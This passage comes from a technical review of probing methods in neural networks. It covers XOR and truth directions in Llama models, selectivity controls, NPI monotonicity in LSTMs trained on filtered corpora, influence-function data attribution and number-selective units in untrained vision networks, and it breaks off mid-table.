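This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores in the trained model, but it could have hidden a weak XOR in the shuffled model. Marks repeated the test on 10,000 inputs with random text, mainly to check that the very low scores disappeared with more data. That version is a weaker test of XOR because the probe on the shuffled model did badly even at detecting whether the second-last word was "true" or "false", and a probe can hardly detect an XOR if it can't detect one of the inputs.

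Attempts to find the effect in other models had mixed results. One researcher combined "Alice" with the sentiment of 100,000 Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes detected the separate features with over 90 per cent accuracy but their XOR with at most 75 per cent, which a probe could achieve by computing "or" instead. Others reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, an XOR probe exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer and only around training step 16,000. These informal checks suggest that language models don't represent the XOR of every two features that probes can detect.

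### Side effect or useful feature

Another researcher used artificial inputs to test whether XOR could arise by accident. He passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random layers with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe could read the XOR of two entries only when the input repeated the same entries many times. Presumably repetition helps because it leaves fewer distinct features for the same number of neurons, so each pair has more influence on which neurons are active. Transformers often carry the same information in several places, but perhaps not in that many. Random layers can therefore produce XOR when the input is repetitive enough, but this doesn't seem to be what happened in Llama-2-13B.

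Training must then have added something, though not necessarily an XOR. With *a* and *n* as 0 or 1,

*a* XOR *n* = *a* + *n* − 2(*a* and *n*).

A model that represents "Alice" and "not" therefore needs only some component that depends on both of them at once, such as "and".

Interference between learned computations could make XOR available to a probe. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention, so a head that retrieves both "Alice" and "not" will retrieve less of each when both are present. Suppose one head passes on the signal *a* and another passes on *a*(1 − 0.1*n*), because "not" takes up a tenth of its attention. The two outputs differ by 0.1*an*, where *an* is the same as "*a* and *n*". A probe can multiply this difference by 20 and subtract it from *a* + *n* to get the XOR exactly, even though nothing in the model computes XOR for a purpose.

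Marks himself leaned towards a related explanation. A trained model may have many features that are useful for other reasons and correlate slightly with "*a* and *n*", such as one that represents a speaker denying something. A probe could add up these weak signals. Shuffling the weights would destroy such features, which fits the results. But Marks was not fully satisfied with this explanation, because a near-perfect probe would need either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

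Others thought that the model might compute some of these XORs because they are useful. A model that has learned to combine "not" with claims might also combine it with anything else in the sentence, including the speaker's name. This doesn't explain "true" XOR "banana". A broader explanation is that early layers compute many combinations before later layers determine which are needed. That would explain both cases, but it would be odd for a network to use so much capacity on XOR in particular, which tends to be hard for networks to learn.

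*Compressed Computation* (2025), a later study, supports the idea of a side effect. It examined a small network trained to compute the "and" of its inputs. The neurons that computed "and" also made XOR linearly readable, although the network wasn't trained to compute XOR. Reading XOR took larger probe weights than reading a single input, with a combined size of 16.3 compared with 6.8 in the study's two formulas. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, so a probe for the input will mostly ignore the XOR direction, which is a second reason why probes still work on new data. The study shows that this can happen in a toy model, but it doesn't establish that it happens in Llama.

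If the XOR is a side effect, comparing a trained network with a shuffled one can be misleading. The feature is present only in the trained network, so it depends on training, but no training example rewarded the model for representing it. Removing the XOR direction and checking whether the model's predictions change could help distinguish a side effect from a useful feature, but Marks's experiments used only probes. Participants in the discussion also proposed setting a network's weights by hand so that it computes many features but no XORs. If probes found XORs in such a network, interference alone would be enough to produce them.

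### Control tasks and selectivity

Marks trained the probes on only about 2,400 statements, each represented by 5,120 numbers. With more numbers per statement than statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training data. Testing on new data catches much of this overfitting, but not if the probe has memorised something that recurs in the test data, such as individual words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure a probe's capacity to memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, to identify each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The model can't have learned this assignment, so the probe has to memorise it. The next table gives the accuracy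 on each task in per cent and the selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

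The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it is also far better at learning random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether a network learned something. In the last row, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers. ELMo's second layer beats these untrained layers by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but this gap probably understates how much it learned. Memorising random tags is much easier with the untrained layers, which suggests that they leave the identity of each word easy to read, and a probe can get most parts of speech right from that alone. With ELMo's second layer, the probe must rely more on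 something the model computed from the context.

Selectivity can't replace the other controls in the XOR experiment. If Marks had given each statement a random label, a probe should have scored about 50 per cent on new statements. An "or" probe would have had a selectivity of 25 points as a detector of XOR, even if the activations contained no XOR. A probe for "Alice" in the shuffled network would also have been highly selective, although the network had lost everything it learned. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used shuffled labels as a control for parity, the extension of XOR to many inputs, in networks trained on that task. Probes scored between 99.97 and 100 per cent on the real labels and about 50 per cent on the shuffled ones. This rules out the probes as the source of the result, but the architecture could still be the source.

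The design of control tasks has also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, which has little to do with how language works. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. This may be because random tags still depend on word identity, which the model represents, so accuracy on them doesn't measure the probe alone.

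### Truth directions under negation

One of Marks's truth probes failed in the way the argument about XOR predicts. It was trained on statements without "not" and did not transfer well to statements with "not". Negation was the feature that stayed constant during training, and its XOR with truth is a strong feature of its own rather than a weak side effect.

The general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues described make this precise. Call them *g* and *p*. The difference between true and false affirmative statements then points along *g* + *p*, and the difference between true and false negated ones along *g* − *p*. The dot product of these two vectors is

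(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|².

If *p* is longer, the two differences point in opposing directions, and a probe trained on affirmative statements tends to get negated ones backwards. If *p* and *g* are the same length, the differences are at right angles and the probe is useless on negated statements. If *g* is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark observed all three stages in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the differences for city statements and their negations pointed in opposite directions. They were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and pointed the same way in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the two-dimensional structure reported by Bürger and colleagues is a stage in the model's processing, observed at a single layer, rather than a fixed property of how models represent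 truth.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested each model at a single layer, and for Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12 or 13, close to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found both directions equally strong. Part of the difference between models could therefore come from how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

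A direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements probably doesn't just measure how plausible the text is, since a plausibility probe would get many negated statements wrong. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to it was 0.85 for affirmative city statements but −0.63 for negated ones. The correlation was negative because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

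They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They had the model judge whether Spanish words had been translated correctly, and shifted its activations along a truth direction taken from the city statements. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model judges a false statement to be true as confidently as it would a true one, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, a direction from affirmative statements alone scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. Adding negated statements raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.97. But with statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", adding the opposite, "*x* is smaller than *y*", reduced the scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

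Other results suggest that the general direction doesn't depend on the English word "not". Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on affirmative and negated English statements, and it was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though it had seen none in training. The input encoding alone can hardly explain these results or the negation directions shared across languages.

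But the direction has limits unrelated to negation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so the model represented some information about their truth. A probe trained on two-city versions scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements, barely better than chance. Models can apparently check a list of two by comparing two facts, without counting. Asking the model whether a statement is correct also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

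## Monotonicity in language models trained without "any" and "ever"

Many expressions besides "not" create a downward monotone position, where a more specific term can validly replace a general one. "Nobody ate cookies" entails "Nobody ate chocolate cookies", and "Mary rarely ate cookies" entails "Mary rarely ate chocolate cookies". The position after "Mary ate" is upward monotone, because "Mary ate chocolate cookies" entails "Mary ate cookies".

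Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words, such as the English "any", "ever" and "yet", that occur mainly in downward monotone positions. "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" isn't. "Any" also sounds natural after "nobody ate" and "Mary rarely ate", so a network that only detects the token "not" can't predict where NPIs will occur. To do that, a network needs either a list of the expressions that allow NPIs or a representation of something those expressions have in common.

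Monotonicity belongs to a position in a sentence, so a list of words would be a poor substitute for the concept. For example, "every dog barked" entails "every small dog barked", but "everyone ate cookies" doesn't entail "everyone ate chocolate cookies". People seem to use the concept itself, because the more plausible they find the inference from "cookies" to "chocolate cookies" in a sentence, the more acceptable they find "any" there.

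In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) introduced filtered corpus training to test whether networks represent monotonicity and whether they need to see NPIs to do so.

### Nine kinds of sentence

The study predates today's large models and uses LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and update a hidden state after each word. Each network has two layers, a hidden state of 650 numbers and 71 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the Llama and Mistral models discussed earlier. The researchers trained five networks, each with different random starting weights, on over 90 million tokens from English Wikipedia.

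The test sentences come from a collection by Warstadt and colleagues (2019) that covers nine environments. Each environment has a downward monotone version, in which an NPI is acceptable, and an upward monotone version that differs in a word or two. A linear probe was trained to distinguish the two versions using the hidden state just before the NPI. In "The dancer was not saying that the guy had profited yet", the NPI is "yet", so the probe's input was the hidden state after "profited".

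The probe was right 97 per cent of the time when its training and test data both included all nine environments. This score alone doesn't show that the networks represent monotonicity, because a probe could reach it by learning that "not", "only" and "rarely" go with one label and "really", "even" and "sometimes" with the other.

The researchers therefore also trained probes on eight environments and tested them on the ninth. A probe not trained on the contrast between "only" and "even" can classify it correctly only if the network represents it similarly to the other contrasts. The next table gives the results in per cent, with networks trained without NPIs in the last column.

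| Environment held out | Example of the contrast | Full text | Text without NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | rarely / sometimes | 93 | 88 |
| Conditionals | if / while | 81 | 89 |
| Negative determiners | no teacher / some teacher | 97 | 94 |
| Sentence negation | was not / was really | 91 | 86 |
| "Only" | only / even | 94 | 95 |
| Quantifiers | every senator / some senator | 78 | 77 |
| Embedded questions | wonder whether / say that | 93 | 89 |
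| Simple questions | did the boy / the boy did | 80 | 78 |
| Superlatives | the oldest dish / the old dish | 66 | 57 |

Networks trained on the full text scored above 90 per cent in five environments. Their scores for conditionals depended heavily on the random start, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the five networks.

The examples suggest that the probe's training data overlapped with two of the test environments. Negative determiners and quantifiers both use "some" as the upward monotone word, so a probe tested on one had already been trained on "some" with the correct label in the other. The best score, 97 per cent, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The scores for adverbs, "only" and embedded questions are better evidence, because their examples share no such word with the other environments.

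Another problem with the labels is that the inference isn't strictly valid in every environment. "Only the boys ate cookies" doesn't entail "Only the boys ate chocolate cookies", since perhaps nobody ate chocolate ones. Simple questions don't entail anything in the ordinary sense. All nine environments certainly allow NPIs, but Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned which inferences are valid or some other property that the environments share.

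### Removing every sentence with an NPI

Another possibility is that the probe detected only whether "any" or "ever" could come next, which is much simpler than monotonicity. A language model predicts the next word, so its hidden state should reflect this. A probe could use that information to tell the two versions apart in every environment.

To rule this out, the researchers removed every sentence containing any of 40 NPI expressions, including "any", "ever", "set foot" and "the slightest". This took out 75,062 of about 3.05 million sentences, or 2.46 per cent. They trained five new networks on the remaining text and fitted new probes. These networks had no examples from which to learn to predict "any" or "ever", yet the probe for all environments still reached 95 per cent.

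The average over the held-out environments fell only from 86 to 84 per cent. Jumelet and colleagues write that none of the drops was significant, but they report no test, and some of the drops look larger than chance. The falls of 5 points for adverbs and 9 points for superlatives are each about four times the standard error estimated from the reported variation between networks, and the fall for superlatives left the probe not far above guessing. The rise for conditionals is well within the variation. NPIs therefore probably help a little, although networks trained with the same number of random sentences removed would be a better comparison.

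The removal was also not quite complete. The researchers did not remove expressions such as "a bit", which also have ordinary uses, so some weaker cues of the same kind stayed in the text. A later paper checked for such leaks by hand. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tried to remove the sentences that show which noun a word such as "himself" refers to, using a deliberately broad filter that removed every sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before such a word. After inspecting a sample of the remaining text, the paper treated a leakage rate of 30 sentences in 1.5 million as negligible. A few leaks would matter little for monotonicity too, unless a network can learn it from very few examples.

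### Removing NPIs from one environment

The second intervention tested whether the networks use monotonicity to predict NPIs or just memorise, for example, that "ever" often follows "rarely". For each environment, the researchers removed the sentences in which an NPI came after one of that environment's expressions. For adverbs, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies" and "Mary didn't eat any cookies". They trained three new networks on each of the nine resulting texts.

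They then checked whether a network gave the NPI a higher probability in the downward monotone version than in the upward one. For simple questions, for instance, "ever" should be more likely after "Did the boy" than after "The boy did". In the next table, "filtered" means that the network's training data contained no NPIs in the environment on which it was tested. Accuracy is in per cent, and 50 is chance.

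| Environment | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered | Median rank, full text | Median rank, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 88 | 81 | 14 | 35 |
| Conditionals | 80 | 65 | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| Negative determiners | 93 | 89 | 16 | 622 |
| Sentence negation | 82 | 69 | 28 | 1,152 |
| "Only" | 84 | 74 | 449 | 1,418 |
| Quantifiers | 79 | 69 | 206 | 1,509 |
| Embedded questions | 85 | 83 | 82 | 297 |
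| Simple questions | 72 | 68 | 14,124 | 28,670 |
| Superlatives | 76 | 72 | 1,248 | 3,288 |

Average accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent, so the networks kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. They must have treated "rarely", for example, as similar to other expressions that NPIs did follow in the training text.

The ranks come from a method that connects the probe to the network's predictions. The network scores a next word by multiplying its hidden state *h* by that word's vector *v* and adding a constant *b*, giving *v · h + b*. The probe has a vector *w*, which points from upward towards downward monotone states. If the hidden state moves a distance *d* along *w*, the word's score changes by *d*(*v · w*), so the words that gain most are those whose vectors align best with *w*.

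Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 vocabulary words by this alignment and took the median rank of 11 NPIs. The best possible median is 6, when the NPIs take the first 11 places, and random vectors would give about 25,000. The probe trained on all environments gave a median of 9. Moving towards "downward monotone" in these networks therefore raises the scores of NPIs more than those of almost any other word.

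The table shows the ranks from probes for single environments. Jumelet and colleagues describe the change after filtering as slight, but this understates it for sentence negation, where the median rank went from 28 to 1,152. That is still within the top 3 per cent of the vocabulary, so the link to NPIs weakened but did not disappear.

Simple questions were an exception. After filtering, their median rank was no better than random, but the networks still gave the NPI a higher probability in the correct version in 68 per cent of cases. Something else must have caused this, perhaps that "The boy did" and "Did the boy" lead to different kinds of words. An accuracy somewhat above 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that a network extended a concept of monotonicity to a new environment. The evidence is best for adverbs and embedded questions, where both the accuracy and the ranks remained good.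 Even this evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared vectors but did not test whether changing the hidden state changed the predictions.

### What the filtered networks could still learn from

The two removals show that the networks don't need particular cues, not that they could do without data. After the first removal, almost 3 million sentences remained, including those with "not", "nobody", "rarely" and "if" but no NPI. By learning to predict the words around these expressions, a network could learn that they behave alike in other ways. Such indirect evidence is still data, and Jumelet and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

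Researchers would have to fit the same probes to an LSTM with random weights to find out how much comes from the architecture. Jumelet and colleagues report no such test and no control for the probe, such as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. They leave newer probing methods to future work. The probe for all environments might do fairly well on an untrained LSTM, since each word enters as a fixed vector. But an LSTM with small random weights keeps only about half of its stored signal at each step, so about a sixty-fourth of the trace of "not" would remain after the six words from "saying" to "profited". It is hard to predict whether a probe could still detect it.

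A random network should do much worse on held-out environments, because nothing has trained it to represent "only" and "rarely" in similar ways. But it could score far from 50 per cent in a particular case by chance, since a probe that happens to put "only" on one side and "even" on the other will get nearly all sentences with those words right or nearly all of them wrong. Researchers would therefore have to average over many untrained networks. Even then, the two environments that share "some" would probably stay above 50 per cent.

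A network might also represent a property that its training never rewarded. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They compared these networks with others trained on an equal number of pairs with varied tenses, and did the same for singular and plural subjects. The table shows the accuracy of the probes, in per cent, for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Chance is 50.

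| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Tense | random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Subject number | random | 68.5 | 69.1 |

Making the property useless had almost no effect on the probes' scores, but starting from random word vectors lowered them considerably. Much of what the probes found therefore came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. A researcher who looked only at the main task would have concluded that it taught the network about tense. The scores with random vectors are harder to explain because the study includes no untrained network. The filter's labels also agreed with the standard ones in only 88 to 89 per cent of cases.

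In a second, fully controlled experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which presumably have less room for irrelevant information.

Pretrained word vectors can't explain the monotonicity results, because Jumelet and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on the filtered text. Incidental encoding could explain part of the 95 per cent score for all environments, because that score requires only that a trace of each word survives. It is less likely to explain the held-out scores, which require different words to leave similar traces.

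### Searching for the sentences that matter

Filtering by hand tests only the cues a researcher thinks of. In 2024, Patil and colleagues extended the method to 15 grammatical phenomena and found that removing direct examples of a phenomenon generally did little harm. Jumelet (2024) likewise concludes in *Finding Structure in Language Models* that language models can generalise from indirect evidence. But these results don't identify which sentences provide that evidence.

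Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a network would change if one training sentence were missing. Let *f* be a measure of the network's error on some grammatical test. Leaving out sentence *i* then changes the error by about

(1/*N*) *q · H*⁻¹*gᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of training sentences, *gᵢ* is the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the error on that sentence, and *q* is the same for the test. The matrix *H* describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. If *q* and *gᵢ* roughly agree, learning the sentence also improves performance on the test, so leaving it out does harm. For a network with 67 million weights, *H* would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the researchers approximated it and checked the result by retraining.

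They used transformers and most of the Wikipedia text that Jumelet and colleagues had used. For each phenomenon, they ranked every sentence except the direct examples, such as those with "only" before an NPI, by a scaled version of this formula. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the text, but kept the direct examples, and trained again from the same initial weights. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the networks preferred the grammatical version.

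| Where the NPI occurs | Full text | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 |
| After "not" | 76.9 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| In questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 |

The influential sentences mattered more than the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five networks. For "only", the direct examples make up 0.09 per cent of the text, about 2,200 sentences, and they were not enough without the others. Removing 60,000 sentences that share vocabulary with the test pairs left the score at 82.4 per cent, so the effect doesn't come from familiar words alone.

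The influential sentences included a word such as "only" or "not", without an NPI after it, more often than random sentences did. Jumelet and colleagues left sentences of this kind in the training data when they removed others, so this finding supports the view that their networks learned from them.

Dai and colleagues' scores add up the log-probabilities of all the words after the first, though, so a comparison between "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join." also depends on the probabilities of the other words and the punctuation. Jumelet and colleagues avoided comparing whole sentences for this reason, and their older networks scored 72 per cent on simple questions, compared with 31 per cent for Dai and colleagues' networks. Some of the fall for "only" could occur because the networks predict ordinary words after "only" less well. Dai and colleagues also warn that where a network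 has barely learned a phenomenon, the removals may just shift its preferences about the test sentences.

Their results also give some reason to doubt that the networks learn one general concept of monotonicity. The researchers grouped the phenomena by how many influential sentences they shared. All forms of subject-verb agreement formed their own group, but the three kinds of NPI did not. NPIs after "not" were grouped with sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", perhaps because both involve negation. If all NPIs depended on a shared concept, one might expect them to share more influential sentences. But two words can come to have similar representations through different training sentences, and the grouping doesn't measure what happens inside the networks.

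Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied the formula to a model's internals by replacing the test error with the behaviour of a single attention head and including only that head's weights. Most of their experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", such a head makes "B" more likely. The most influential passages were highly repetitive, including computer markup and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

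The researchers tested this in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, during the part of training in which the heads form. Ignoring up to a tenth of the passages, chosen for their influence, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating such passages made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random passages had almost no effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in every condition, and continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the passages in that period.

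Induction heads probably still form because repetition occurs throughout ordinary text, so whatever remains in the training data is enough. A researcher who saw only the final networks might wrongly conclude that induction heads don't depend on the data. Negation is similarly common, so a network that still represents monotonicity when trained without NPIs may have had plenty of other evidence. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to latents of sparse autoencoders, but only to show examples of influential passages. They did not trace a negation latent or remove the passages behind one.

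## Number-selective units in untrained vision networks

In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST reported that a vision network with random weights contains units that respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. (A unit is a single value in a layer's output.) The network had no training, unlike those in filtering experiments, which still learn from the text that remains. Theirs is the best-known claim that a quantity concept comes from a network's structure alone, which would make it a strong architectural bias. The claim builds on earlier work with a trained network.

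### Counting dots with an object-recognition network

People and many animals can estimate how many items they see without counting them. In monkeys and crows, some neurons respond most to a preferred number of items and less to numbers further from it. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a convolutional network. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, so each filter responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. The network had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "box turtle" and "tennis ball", a task that did not require counting.

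The researchers showed the network 336 images with 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30. Since more dots usually cover more area and spread more widely, they used three sets of images, with seven images per number in each:

- In the standard set, all dots had a radius of about 7 pixels.
- In the first control set, the total area of the dots was always 1,200 pixels, and the average distance between them stayed about the same.
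- In the second control set, the items had various shapes, and the outline around the whole group stayed the same for numbers above four.

For each unit in the last layer before classification, an analysis of variance tested whether the response depended on the number of dots, on the stimulus set, or on a combination of the two. A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant at *p* < 0.01 and the other two effects were not. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. Their responses peaked at a preferred number and fell off gradually on both sides. The peaks were wider for larger numbers but about equally wide on a logarithmic scale, as they are for number-selective neurons in monkeys.

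Nasr and colleagues then trained a small additional network to judge from these units whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 per cent of the time on new images, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to see objects. However, they did not test an untrained network for comparison.

### The same result with random weights

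Kim and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network for recognising objects. In a version presented at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), they made an untrained AlexNet by randomly permuting the weights of a trained one, much as Marks shuffled Llama's weights. The published version used randomly initialised weights.

Two other teams found number-selective units in untrained copies of the network from the 2019 study. Zhang and Wu, in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, drew the weights uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1, and 12.8 per cent of the units passed the test, more than in the trained network. Weights from a normal distribution gave similar peaks. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found 16.9 per cent, averaged over 100 sets of random weights, using images with no more than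 four dots. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of random weights, and units can pass without the network learning to recognise objects.

Kim and colleagues saw the number units in untrained networks as evidence that innate abilities can emerge from random connections. Zhang and Wu considered it absurd that an untrained network should have such units, and took the result as proof that the test was flawed.

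### How random weights can produce a preferred number

Kim and colleagues explain the peaks as combinations of simpler responses in earlier layers. Each bright dot adds to the total response of a random filter with mostly positive weights, so the response rises with the number of dots. Each dot subtracts from the response of a filter with mostly negative weights. If that filter responds positively to an empty display, for instance because of a constant, its response falls as dots appear. The next layer sums these rising and falling responses with random weights.

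Two straight lines add up to another straight line, which can only have its highest point at one end. For a peak in the middle, the responses must curve, for example because they level off. The following invented responses show how this works:

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising response *R* | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling response *F* | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
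| *R* + *F* | 10 | 13 | **14** | 13 | 10 |
| *R* + 2*F* | 20 | **22** | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| 2*R* + *F* | 10 | 17 | 21 | **22** | 20 |

A unit that computes *R* + *F* has a preferred number of 4. If it also subtracts 10, its responses become 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, which is a clear peak. Giving more weight to the falling response moves the peak to 2, and giving more weight to the rising one moves it to 8. The peak depends only on the balance between the two weights, so a unit can prefer 4 without having learned to.

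But random weights are negative about as often as they are positive, and in this example the sum can peak in the middle only if both weights are positive. If only the weight on *R* is positive, the sum is highest at 16, and if only the weight on *F* is positive, it is highest at 1. If both are negative, the sum dips in the middle and is highest at one of the ends. At least three quarters of random combinations are therefore highest at the smallest or the largest number shown. This may be why Nasr and Nieder found that the preferred numbers of units in their untrained network were skewed towards the extremes.

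A related abstract on the neuroscience platform World Wide extends the explanation to comparisons. In a randomly initialised AlexNet, the researchers found units that respond to a particular proportion of white to black dots, or to a particular difference between their numbers, regardless of the total. Combining responses that increase with the number of white dots and the number of black dots, using random weights, was enough to produce both kinds of unit.

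The 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues seems to contradict the mechanism. They found that units with steadily rising or falling responses made up only 0.5 per cent of the last layer and 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of the two layers before it. When they set these units to zero, the number-selective units remained largely unchanged. However, they counted a unit as rising or falling only if it also passed the test for number selectivity. A unit whose response rises with number and also depends on dot size would fail that test but could still contribute to a peak in the next layer. They also examined only the trained network, where the peaks may arise differently.

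### Units that prefer an empty display

Nasr and Nieder added images with no dots to test whether the network treats zero as a number. Empty images are all the same, so the network would respond identically to each one, but the statistical test needs some variation. To create it, they multiplied the outputs of the convolutional units by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The noise had little effect on object recognition.

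In the trained network, 20 per cent of the number-selective units preferred the empty display, which is the share an even spread over the five numbers from 0 to 4 would give. In the untrained network, 32.6 per cent preferred it. The untrained units' responses also varied far more, with an average standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 after training. Nasr and Nieder conclude that number representations exist without training but become "more pronounced and mature" with it.

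In the trained network, units that preferred zero responded more to one dot than to two, and more to two than to three. A classifier that used the number-selective units to compare images also confused zero with one more often than with two. Nasr and Nieder take this as evidence that the network places zero at the start of a number line, next to one.

The rising-and-falling mechanism offers a simpler interpretation. A unit whose response falls with every added dot will prefer 1 if the images contain 1 to 30 dots, and 0 if they also include an empty display. Adding the empty display changes the unit's preferred number but not what it computes. About 31 per cent of the number-selective units in the 2019 study preferred 1, the smallest number shown, so it isn't surprising that many units prefer 0 when 0 is the smallest.

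Nasr and Nieder also trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the activity of the trained network's number-selective units, then switched off the units that preferred zero. The classifier became worse at recognising empty displays, but switching off the same number of other units had no such effect. This shows that the classifier relied on the zero units, as expected, since its training data included their activity. It doesn't show that the network itself uses them, and Nasr and Nieder did not repeat the experiment on the untrained network.

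### Why the units disappear in larger samples

Zhang and Wu mainly object that the number of selective units depends on how many images researchers use. They repeated the 2019 analysis on the object-recognition network with more images for each combination of number and set. Only about 2 per cent of the units qualified as number-selective with 20 images instead of seven, and none did with 80. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network.

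*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) mentions the possibility that the original units were a statistical coincidence. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1 per cent of units whose responses don't depend on number will appear to depend on it, so up to about 370 of the 37,632 units tested could have passed by chance. That is only a tenth of the 3,601 that passed. In one of the reviews that the conference NeurIPS published with Zhang and Wu's paper, the reviewer estimated that just 1 per cent of the selected units were false positives, but the 1 per cent applies to all the units tested.

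Chance can't explain the fall to zero either. The rate of false positives doesn't depend on the number of images, so chance passes should have kept the share near 1 per cent. The more likely cause is the criterion's other requirement, that the set has no significant effect, because a small sample can easily miss such an effect. Suppose a unit responds more to one set than to another, by a fifth of its usual variation between images. With seven images for each of the 16 numbers, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to be significant, so the unit can pass, but with 80 images per number it is about 5 standard errors and the unit fails.

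The larger samples suggest that the units respond to number but also, at least slightly, to the size, spacing or shape of the dots. This undermines the claim that they represent number in the abstract. But it doesn't rule out that they carry information about number, since a unit could fail the test even if it depended strongly on number and only weakly on size.

Zhang and Wu also trained the same kind of network to name the number of dots, using images from all three sets. About 60 per cent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination, so the test isn't impossible to pass with a large sample. But a network can also be good at judging number without such units. Brandes and colleagues used pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, instead of dots, and trained one network to recognise the objects and another to name their number. With 16,000 test images, fewer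 units passed in the number-trained network than in the other:

| Training | Study | Numbers shown | Images | Units passing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
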